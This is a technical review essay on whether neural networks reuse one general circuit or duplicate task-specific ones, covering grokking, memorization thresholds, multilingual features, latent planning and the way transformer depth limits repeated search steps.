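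Wurgaft and colleagues' results conflict with the claim that extra training above the task-diversity threshold only strengthens the general solution. Raventós and colleagues found that the distance between the network and ridge regression, the general solution, shrank during training. Wurgaft and colleagues compared that distance with the network's distance to the memorizing predictor, which shrank faster. Both observations can be correct, since a network can approach both predictors when they are close together. But they make it less certain that a network above the threshold would stay general however long it trained.

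Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of the MLP, from 32 to 512 neurons in the main experiments. Wider networks memorized over a larger range of task numbers, and β fell as width increased. Even a small change in β can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memorizing predictor compresses to 10,000 bits and the general one to 1,000. The complexity term is 47 when β = 0.5 but 17 when β = 0.4, so far less training is needed to overcome it. On this account, the complexity penalty is weaker in larger models.

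On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' regression answers. However, file size is a rough measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer to learn. In three versions of the classification task, the researchers had to multiply the size of the general predictor's code by five to get a good fit. And because β is a fitted constant, the link between width and complexity is an interpretation of the results, and wider networks might simply memorize faster.

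### A race between memorizing and copying

The explanation in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) centers on learning speed. Nguyen and Reddy trained a small transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each item was a random list of 63 numbers with one of two labels. The network saw 100 labelled items and then one of them again without its label. It could find the earlier copy and read off the label, or it could remember the label from training. When the training data contained far fewer than 10,000 different items, the network remembered the labels. When the data contained far more, it learned to copy the label from the earlier item, so it could also handle items that were not in the training data.

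In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model of this network, the attention layer does the copying and the MLP does the memorizing. Neither takes parameters from the other. They compete because both learn from the same errors, so once the MLP has memorized the labels, there is no error left to train the copying circuit. The copying circuit forms if

n√(2π) · e^(−s) < 2∫c(t)dt,

where n is the number of labelled items in the input and s is the copying circuit's strength at the start of training. The left side is the amount of training the copying circuit needs. On the right, c(t) is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label at time t. It starts at one half and falls as the MLP memorizes, so the integral measures the training signal left over for copying.

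The MLP was able to memorize every dataset that Nguyen and Reddy tried it on, from 500 to 50,000 items, so the switch at about 10,000 happened well below the network's capacity. The time needed to memorize the items grew roughly as the 0.7th power of their number, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The copying circuit needs the same amount of training regardless of the number of items, so with enough items it forms before the MLP has finished memorizing them.

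The model also predicts that the threshold grows as n^1.43, where n is the number of labelled items in the input. Nguyen and Reddy measured n^1.41 in the original transformer. This is good evidence for a race, because if the threshold came from a limit on how many labels the MLP can store, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend on the length of the input.

The copying circuit could fade later. When weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the MLP, the MLP slowly finished memorizing, and the copying circuit no longer reduced the loss enough to offset its weight decay penalty. With very uneven data, the network would see many items too rarely to store them, so memorizing might never finish, and copying would then keep its advantage.

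These results count against the second premise of the spare-capacity argument, at least in this network, because the network came to rely on a general circuit while it still had room to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy caution that capacity could decide the outcome in other networks, and it is unclear how well their model describes larger networks with many interacting circuits.

### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

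A network that memorizes first can still end up with a general solution. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new inputs, then learns to handle new inputs after much more training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, 2023) studied this in small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

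Their explanation depends on how efficient each circuit is. A network gives each possible answer a score, and a higher score for the correct answer lowers the loss. Higher scores generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

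Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit must store each new sum, so it needs larger weights to score all the correct answers as highly as before. A general circuit already answers the new sum correctly and does not have to change. Memorizing may be more efficient for a few sums, but the general circuit is more efficient beyond some critical dataset size.

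Varma and colleagues checked this by measuring the two kinds of circuit separately. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights to reach a given score as the dataset grew. In networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit, the weights needed did not depend on dataset size.

They also predicted that a network could lose a general solution it already had. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks answered every sum correctly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell almost to zero. As the theory predicts, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, because weight decay penalizes both circuits. The same loss of a general solution, called "ungrokking", also occurred in other tasks. Near the critical size, a few of 200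 networks trained from scratch settled on a mixture of the two solutions, and one of them reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

Ungrokking is difficult to explain by capacity alone, because the network had the same number of parameters throughout. It had already learned the general circuit but kept it only when there was enough data to favor it.

The reasoning about sums can also apply to planning tasks, with a shared planner in place of the general circuit. But new sums have the same format as old ones, so the experiment doesn't include the work of translating each new task into a common format.

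The theory also has gaps. Grokking can occur without weight decay, although usually more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) mentions work that instead links grokking to a shift from the lazy regime to feature learning. In this kind of arithmetic, memorizing and general circuits are clearly distinct, but language models probably have many circuits in between.

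*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also varies the size of the network. It uses division modulo a prime number, with half of all possible problems as training data. The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the new ones. Somewhat larger networks learned both together, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training problems. Only networks above a certain size memorized first and generalized later.

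The time a network took to memorize random answers depended mainly on how much of its capacity they filled. A curve fitted to the measurements puts this at about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data faster and are more likely to do so before they find the general solution. With enough data, this effect should disappear. The paper predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would consistently memorize first. At 197 and 199, no size memorized first in all ten runs. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) notes that earlier studies often found that data beyond the critical size also makes generalization faster.

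### Growing the model and the tasks together

Across these experiments, larger networks sometimes favour the general solution and sometimes the memorizing one:

| Experiment | What became larger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled digits | Transformer | The general solution appeared if there were also enough tasks |
| Regression, small model | Width or depth | The network needed more tasks to switch to the general solution |
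| Regression, base model | Width | No effect on the threshold |
| Urns | MLP width | The network memorized over a larger range of task numbers |
| Modular division | Width | The network began to memorize before it generalized |

The results are compatible because model size can affect both the general and the task-specific solution. A transformer that is too small, or has too little state, cannot learn from examples in a general way. Once it can, further growth makes memorizing faster and easier, so growth favours the general solution only if the number of tasks also increases.

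Of the two regression models, the small one had 4 layers, a width of 64 and a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The base model had 8 layers, a width of 128 and a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. If both train on 10,000 tasks, the small model is above its threshold, so further training moves it towards ridge regression, while the base model is below its threshold and moves towards memorizing. If the base model trains on 40,000 tasks, it also moves towards ridge regression.

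The base model has about eight times as many parameters in its layers, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But Raventós and colleagues found that widening the base model further did not raise its threshold. They suggest that capacity affects the threshold only up to a point.

A simpler model shows one way size could raise the threshold. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, worked out exactly how a single simplified attention layer learns regression. For tasks with D inputs, the layer has D(D + 1) trainable weights that matter, and each training task supplies one equation that they should satisfy. With 100 inputs there are 10,100 weights, so if there are only 5,000 tasks, the weights can change in at least 5,100 independent directions without affecting any training answer. Their solution implies that, without weight decay, the weights keep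 their random starting values in these directions, which can cause errors on new tasks. Weight decay gradually removes these starting values. The model cannot show what would happen if only the network grew, because its number of weights is tied to the number of inputs.

If the network grows but the tasks stay the same, task-specific solutions should persist according to the spare-capacity argument. The results mostly support this, although faster memorization explains them at least as well as spare capacity does. A larger network can favour general solutions when the variety of tasks grows too, as the shared-payoff argument predicts.

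It is hard to say which case describes language models, because more text does not necessarily contain more kinds of task. In regression, adding examples without adding tasks made the network worse at new tasks when the number of tasks was below the threshold. Raventós and colleagues point out that researchers do not yet know how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them. The regression experiments also repeated each task unusually often. A standard run trained the base model on 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 for each of 16,384 tasks. Rare tasks in a language model's training data come up much less often, which gives the model less opportunity to memorize them.

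### Memorized tasks and duplicated circuits

A network can memorize tasks without having a separate circuit for each one. The memorizing formula for regression contains a different list of weights for every task, but it applies the same steps to each list. It predicts the targets, compares the predictions with the examples and calculates how much the task should count. A single circuit could carry out these steps for all 10,000 tasks, so the tasks would share nearly all of the network's computation.

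The network could use one shared circuit for all the tasks, or 10,000 small circuits that each recognise one task and produce its weights. Both arrangements would give the same answers. Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues identified the solutions mainly by comparing the networks' answers with the formulas, so their results do not show which arrangement the networks used. Nguyen and Reddy come closer to describing the circuits, but they compared stored labels with a copying circuit. They did not compare one shared circuit with several separate ones that do the same job.

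In the planning example, a network might use one planner for a thousand towns but memorize their road maps. It would fail in a new town because it could not read an unfamiliar map. Another network might have a route planner that works in any town, a scheduler for any set of meetings and a solver for any sliding-tile puzzle. Each would be general for its own kind of task, but the network would have three separate planners.

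Most of these experiments also use a single kind of task in a single format. The transformer that learned from digits and then classified clothing came closest to transferring between kinds, but both tasks involved sorting images into ten classes. A more direct test of whether a network duplicates computation across kinds of task would be to train it on regression, urns and classification together, vary the number of tasks of each kind, and check whether the same change to the step that compares stored tasks with examples affects all three.

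## What changes inside language models as they grow

A larger language model usually has newer training data and a different training procedure than a smaller one. If it also shares more computation across tasks, the extra parameters may not be the reason. This is less of a problem with small experimental networks, which researchers can enlarge without changing the tasks.

### Features shared across languages

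Translations are a convenient way to test whether a model shares computation. A question in French and its Chinese translation require the same reasoning but have almost no tokens in common, so a model could use one circuit for both or a separate circuit for each.

Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced how it arrived at each answer. They used the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a more interpretable component that breaks activations down into features. Each feature should ideally respond to a single concept. In all three languages, features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness, and other features then selected a word in the right language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed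 as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages.

To find out how common this is, they translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard index of the features active in the two versions and compared it with the index for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

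This result fits the shared-payoff argument, but it compares only two models. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size or training data, and Haiku may have seen more French and Chinese than the smaller model. Each model also needs its own transcoder, so a better transcoder could make one model appear to share more. The measure counts features active anywhere in a paragraph, so it is better evidence of shared concepts than of shared circuits.

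Sharing of this kind also appears in models not made by Anthropic. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixes of languages and found that the models used highly similar features across languages (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*).

Longer training can increase the overlap even when model size stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared versions of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, after 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens. The two versions did about equally well on a test of grammatical agreement, but the later one shared many more features across languages, especially those written in Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features that detect punctuation or brackets, which is weak evidence of shared grammar.

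Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for a trend across 20 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each of six languages, they identified the neurons whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on text in that language. They then calculated

shared neuron ratio = (neurons that matter in all six languages) / (average number that matter in one language but not in all six).

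The ratio rose with each generation of similarly sized models, for example from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. Size can't explain this increase, so it must come from changes in data, training or design. The ratio is a rough measure, because a neuron that matters in five of the six languages counts against sharing.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much more a model's text prediction worsened when they removed its shared neurons than when they removed the same number of other language neurons. In the Qwen1.5 models, removing either group did about equal damage. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing shared neurons often did orders of magnitude more damage. Across three Llama models, this measure increased with size, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. But the largest model belongs to an earlier release than the other two, so its training also differed.

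The BLOOM models allow a cleaner comparison because they were trained on the same multilingual corpus. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied the versions with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 MLP neurons that best detected the concept in each language. In the smaller model, two languages shared about 83 of these 500 neurons on average. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, since the model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons.

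Riemenschneider and Frank then activated the neurons they had identified from Spanish text about earthquakes. Early in training, this made the smaller model write about earthquakes in Spanish. By the end of training, it made the model write about them mostly in English. The neurons had come to represent the concept largely independently of the language.

Languages became more closely aligned during training at both sizes. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity forces models to merge representations that start out separate, which is the second premise of the spare-capacity argument. They cite Dufter and Schütze's earlier observation that overparameterization may hinder multilingual performance. However, their experiments mainly follow changes over training time. If scarcity were the main cause, the larger model, with 13 times as many parameters, might merge less. Both models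 merged representations, but this does not rule out scarcity as the main cause, because both may have been short of capacity.

### Interference between languages

Adding languages to the training data can make a model worse at the languages it already had. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality and usually attribute it to competition for limited capacity.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this interference in models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they kept the total training data at 25 billion tokens and changed only the model size and the number of languages. Adding languages raised the loss less in larger models. They summarized their results with the formula

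L = L_∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens per language. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The next term is the loss due to limited size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. The fitted exponents were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore multiplies the size term by 4^0.11 ≈ 1.16 and the data term by 4^(−0.04) ≈ 0.95. The extra languages take up capacity, but they also help the model learn each language from less text.

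Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model can cover four times as many languages at the same loss if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much training text in total. That is 32% less text per language. The figure of 1.4 suggests that languages share much of the model. If each language used only its own equal part, with N/K parameters, the size term would be

A/(N/K)^α = A·K^α/N^α,

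so φ would equal α, and four times as many languages would need four times as many parameters. The estimate of 1.4 implies that φ is only about a quarter of α.

However, the formula does not show that larger models share more. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the size term by 1.16 at any model size, and the penalty shrinks only because the size term is smaller in a larger model. If limited size adds 0.5 to a small model's loss and 0.1 to a large model's, quadrupling the languages raises the loss by about 0.08 in the small model and 0.016 in the large one, even if both share the same proportion of their circuits.

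Interference can also decrease for opposite reasons. A model might use one circuit in the same way for French and Spanish, so that examples in either language improve it for both, or it might use separate circuits, so that French examples can't damage the Spanish one. Either arrangement would reduce the loss penalty from training on both languages.

Results from mixtures of experts show why separation is a serious possibility. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Dag, Srivastava and colleagues trained models with 93 to 590 million active parameters on up to 200 languages. Their router sent each token to one expert per layer. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12, but the increase was 83% smaller with 32 experts than in an ordinary model. The compared models had the same number of active parameters and the same amount of training text per language,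 so the difference came from the experts.

With 32 experts, languages can avoid using the same parameters, but each language did not necessarily have its own. Dag and colleagues cite earlier work in which routers separated languages in the early and late layers and mixed them in the middle ones. Sharing and separation could therefore both contribute, in different parts of the same model. Dag and colleagues also cite designs that reduce interference by separation alone, giving each language its own modules.

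Better data can also reduce interference. *UberWeb* (2026) reports that carefully selecting training text in each language improves transfer between languages, and argues that this shifts the main limit from model capacity to data quality. A smaller penalty in a newer, larger model might therefore come mostly from better data rather than from its circuits. To distinguish sharing from separation, researchers would have to disable a circuit that the model uses for French and check whether its Spanish gets worse.

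### Choosing a word before writing it

Planning resembles search more than translation does. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models come from one family, so their data and training differed much less than those of models from different generations.

They define a model as planning if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that representation is unlikely to help produce the next word, "is", which would follow whatever the capital was. The example is therefore unlikely to involve backward planning.

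The definition is strict because a model's activations can contain clues about a later word without the model using those clues. Hanna and Ameisen trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's activations, which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story. The classifier did fairly well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a story that led to a different animal, each model they tested switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

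The main test used descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Of 458 descriptions, 105 called for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

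A second test used subtraction, with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which the model should continue with "is 1". When the answer required "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion-parameter model was right slightly less than half the time, and the two largest were always right. The small models could subtract, since they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", but they did not use the result in time to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still gave the correct number, while the 14-billion-parameter model often changed the number to match the verb.

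To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to break down the output of each MLP. When the largest model chose "an", features for "accountant" were already active, and they activated other features that promote "an". To test this, the researchers set the features for the planned word to zero in cases that a model got right, and the model became less likely to choose "an". In cases that it got wrong, they multiplied those features by five, and the model became much more likely to choose "an". Multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models chose by default.

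The researchers also tested whether the features for the planned word promote "an" directly, because "accountant" and "an" often occur together. They repeated the changes while holding the model's other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the features must work largely through later steps.

Multiplying the features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When these models failed, far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded, while the largest model had many active in both cases. The medium-sized models seem to have partly developed the mechanism but not activated it reliably.

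The features for "accountant" also represent accountants in other contexts, so they do not appear to be specific to planning. The model reuses an existing concept to plan, and the ability that depends on this reuse improved with model size.

Training mattered as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen compared the models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. From 1.7 billion parameters up, the base versions chose "an" correctly slightly more often. In the subtraction test, only the instruction-trained models learned to choose "is" reliably.

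Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that learning from existing text puts little pressure on models to plan. Even if a model would have chosen "a", the training text supplies the correct "an", and the model can continue from there. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan, whatever its size.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, the models had to choose between the articles "el" and "la". Larger models did better, but none chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the features for the planned word had almost no effect. The researchers found only a few such features, and these responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. So a concept shared between languages may lack a detail that one of them needs.

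Chinese has measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. In ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for the planned noun with those from another sentence. Larger models generally switched to the other sentence's measure word more often, with the rate rising from 20% to 52%.

### Rhyming couplets

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only a word or two ahead, while writing a rhyming couplet can involve planning a whole line. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes planned a line around its rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote toward that word.

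Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models the first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or 80% if matching vowels also counted. But the larger models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near its end, features that detect the end of a line of verse directed attention heads to the end of the first line. These heads copied information about how that line ending sounded, which led to a rhyming word.

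The researchers tested forward planning by suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given how often they failed to rhyme without any intervention.

The test of backward planning was less successful. If a model had planned its line around the new rhyme, the words before the rhyme should have made the model more likely to produce it. The researchers removed the last word from each new line and from the original line, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the rhyme about as often in both cases. Steering had changed the wording of the line, but not clearly in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

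A few couplets showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In the largest model, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features like this in simple stories, the model sometimes added words that led up to the intended word, such as "had a recurring" before "dream". Only about 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the intended word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding text. The smaller models did this less often.

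Haiku can plan a line of verse, but comparing it with the Qwen models does not establish how large a model has to be to do this, because the models come from different companies and differ in data and training.

### Separate planning abilities

The successful circuits share a pattern in which features for a planned word activate features that choose an earlier word. But Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models do not use one circuit for every planning task. In their account, a model learns to plan for a task if it has enough capacity and the task is common enough to matter to the loss. A small model may learn to choose "an" but not to plan a couplet, because it lacks the capacity to learn both and articles are much more frequent.

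On this account, a larger model gains more planning circuits rather than one that covers more tasks. The spare-capacity argument predicts a similar outcome, but these circuits do not necessarily duplicate each other. They need different final steps, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, while the choice between "is" and "are" depends on grammatical number. There would be duplication only if the model used separate circuits for a step that both tasks need, such as keeping the planned word active until the model has chosen the word before it. The experiments did not test whether changing such a step in one task has the same effect in the other.

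These tasks also require very little search among alternatives, because the description of an accountant points to one obvious word and the subtraction has one answer. The results show that larger Qwen models are better at using a later word to choose an earlier one, but not that the models generate several possible plans and select the best.

### Shared concepts, procedures and search

Tasks can share computation at several levels. A shared concept is a representation that several tasks use, such as the features for "accountant". A shared procedure is a sequence of steps that several tasks use, such as adding two numbers. Shared search, or unified search, is one kind of shared procedure. In the planning example, two separate planners could use the same feature for distance from the goal and the same circuit to add up the cost of a plan. The network would then have a shared concept and a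 shared procedure but no unified search.

The evidence is strongest for the existence of shared concepts. Researchers have found them in models from several developers, both by using transcoders and by examining individual neurons, and have changed models' outputs by activating them. The evidence that larger models share concepts more widely is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing Haiku with a smaller model. Huh and colleagues' proposal concerns similarity between separate models, so it doesn't strengthen that evidence.

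There is good evidence for shared procedures from individual models. In Haiku, Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for oppositeness with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in English, French and Chinese, although the researchers had to make the new features six times as active as usual. The same change had the same effect in each language, as we would expect if the languages shared a procedure.

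Haiku also has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active in ordinary sums, in a table of rising costs and in academic citations, where the model can work out a journal issue's year from its volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's predicted year in a citation changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku therefore uses at least part of its addition procedure in very different contexts. Kumar and colleagues, in contrast, inferred that GPT-3 added pencils and chickens by different means. The two models differ in much more than size, so this contrast does not show that growth in scale leads models to use the same addition procedure across contexts.

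Simple counts of components are a poor way to fill this gap. In the Pythia models, circuit overlap fell as the models grew, even within a single task, and the number of neurons a Gemma 3 model needs does not show whether different tasks need the same ones.

The evidence for shared search is weakest. The Qwen experiments compare several model sizes and test causes directly, but they found short-range planning that varied from task to task. They used models with at most 14 billion parameters, which struggle with harder planning problems, so they don't show what much larger models do. Researchers could test for shared search by changing one planning step in models of several sizes and recording how many kinds of task are affected in the same way.

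## How network architecture limits the reuse of a search routine

A planner usually repeats the same step many times to complete a plan. An ordinary transformer uses each layer only once per forward pass, so even a planner shared by every task may need several copies of that step. Changes to a network's design affect reuse across tasks differently from reuse across steps.

### One copy for every step

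Suppose the example network is looking for the fastest drive between two towns. Let d_k(v) be the shortest time found for reaching town v along at most k roads, and let c(u, v) be the time it takes to drive the road from u to v. One step of a simple search is

d_{k+1}(v) = min(d_k(v), min over u of [d_k(u) + c(u, v)]).

Each step extends every route found so far by one road and keeps the fastest route to each town. If the fastest route to the destination uses five 10-minute roads and another uses two 35-minute roads, the search finds the 70-minute route after two steps and the 50-minute route after five.

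A programmer would write this step once and put it in a loop. In a transformer, if layer 10 carries out the first step, its result goes on to layer 11 and can't return to layer 10 during the same forward pass. Layer 11 therefore needs its own weights for the second step, and so on up to layer 14. If s is the table of times and F is the step, the transformer computes

s₁ = F(s₀; θ₁), s₂ = F(s₁; θ₂), …, s₅ = F(s₄; θ₅),

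where training has to find five sets of weights that all do the same thing. A recurrent network, such as the LSTMs in earlier sections, computes

s₁ = F(s₀; θ), s₂ = F(s₁; θ), …, s₅ = F(s₄; θ),

with a single set. If the step takes 2 million parameters, the transformer spends 10 million on a planner for five roads and the recurrent network spends 2 million. For a trip of eight roads, the recurrent network can run the step three more times, but the transformer has no copies left.

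Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights to every position in the text in parallel, and no position's result goes back through the same layer. The architecture therefore limits how many successive steps a search can take, but not how many alternatives it can compare at once. For example, one layer could compare the roads out of thirty towns.

Each of the five copies works on the result of the one before, so they are not clones. They are not cross-task duplication either, because the network could use the same five copies for routes, meetings and puzzles. It would then have unified search, with the search step repeated across layers.

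### Whether search is a simple solution

This limit weakens one argument for expecting large models to learn search. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) used double descent to argue that larger models are in some sense simpler than smaller ones when both reach zero training error on the same data. Search procedures are simple, compressed ways of choosing what to do, so he saw this greater simplicity as a reason to expect search even as models grow.

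*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a forum post, argues that search is not simple for a neural network. A loop is short in most programming languages because they have built-in instructions for repetition. A transformer needs separate weights for each round of the loop, so the procedure is no longer compact. The post also argues that gradient descent is unlikely to produce the same step in several layers. It adjusts each weight according to how that change alone would affect the loss, so the layers would have to arrive at the step independently. The post exempts recurrent networks from this argument.

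Readers of the post gave two reasons why the copies might form anyway. An attention layer is close to computing one step of gradient descent, so each layer might easily learn one. And a layer that computes a useful step lowers the loss even if no other layer does anything similar. In the route example, two copies are enough to find the 70-minute route. A third and fourth would not help with that trip, but they would help with trips whose best routes use three or four roads. Training could therefore add copies one at a time, provided the data include trips of many lengths.

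According to the post, a paper on gradient descent inside transformers does not refute this argument, because it studied a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems. Even if copies of the search step can form gradually, the later ones have less to learn from. If one trip in a hundred needs five roads, the fifth copy gets a useful signal from only 1% of trips, whereas the single step in a recurrent network learns from every road of every trip.

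Ivan Vendrov has argued that search is a poor use of a fixed amount of computation. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, however, he accepted that general ways of producing rules of thumb, such as dropping constraints, are a strong reason to expect training to favour something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. Recursive structure, where a problem is solved by solving smaller problems of the same kind, would strengthen this bias, but only in recurrent networks. He noted that the popular transformers of 2022 were not recurrent, though recurrent designs might come back.

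### Facts that a network needs twice

Two-step factual questions are a simple test of whether a transformer can use one operation twice in a row. To answer "When was Barack's wife born?" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to look up Barack's wife and then Michelle's year of birth. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. It is easier than search because it involves no choice between alternatives, but the second lookup has to start from the result of the first.

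In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities, each linked to 20 others. The training data included every fact individually, as well as many two-step questions. These questions used only 95% of the facts, so the network saw the other 5% only individually.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions built from the 95%. With about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, an example of grokking. But it had still not learned to answer two-step questions built from the remaining 5% after 2 million steps.

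Wang and colleagues traced the cause by replacing activations and checking which later results changed. The first five layers look up the first fact and store the entity that connects it to the second, such as Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact. They can't use weights in the lower layers, so they need their own copy of every fact that serves as a second step. Nothing in training led them to store the 5% of facts that had never been used that way.

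Storing facts twice can still be efficient. In one experiment, the training data had nine two-step answers for every fact. A network that memorized everything would store ten items per fact, while the general circuit stores at most two. Varma and colleagues' reasoning about efficient circuits implies that training should eventually favour the general circuit, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay sped up the shift to it.

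The same study also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. This task also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both at once in its lower layers. It stored each fact only once and could compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a training comparison. The repeated copies therefore come from having to do the lookups in order, not from needing more than one fact.

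Larger networks learned in fewer steps but still failed to combine the 5%. Sharing parameters across layers improved performance on those questions, so the obstacle in this experiment was the arrangement of the weights rather than their number.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two steps separately. Using a similar network and data, they found that the network could answer when the first fact had appeared only on its own in training, but not when the second had. The network represented the middle entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it. When they replaced this representation with one from a different fact about the same entity, a fully trained network usually still gave the right answer. The failure therefore had to come from the upper layers.

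For single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output, which a linear formula could reproduce almost perfectly. The upper layers had not been trained to start from an entity and look something up. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in two ways. First, they trained the upper layers further, with the missing facts presented as internal activations, which helped substantially. Second, they gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the network ran one block twice. It could then answer every kind of two-step question without a further training stage.

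*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the same mismatch between layers. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers output the middle entity, but the later layers do not process it the way the early layers would process a name in the question.

### Two-step questions in language models

The pattern is less clear in pretrained language models than in these small networks. *Back Attention* (2025) describes a hypothesis that models store facts mainly in early layers, so a first step that finishes too late leaves no suitable layers for the second. The paper notes that higher layers store facts too, which counts against the simplest version of this hypothesis. But the paper's proposed change, letting lower layers read the results of higher ones, raised accuracy for four language models on five reasoning datasets. This suggests that the one-way order of layers limits pretrained models, even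 if they store some facts in several places.

However, the steps of a real model may not follow the order of its layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined at which layers each entity in a chain of facts could be decoded from a model's activations. For four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer could be decoded at the last token from about layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate entity only from about layer 19. A model that looked up one fact after another should show the opposite order. Llama 3 might instead have associated words in the question directly with the answer, which would need neither a second lookup nor a second copy.

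In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu supplied the necessary facts in the prompt, so the models did not need to have stored them. The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing randomly among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

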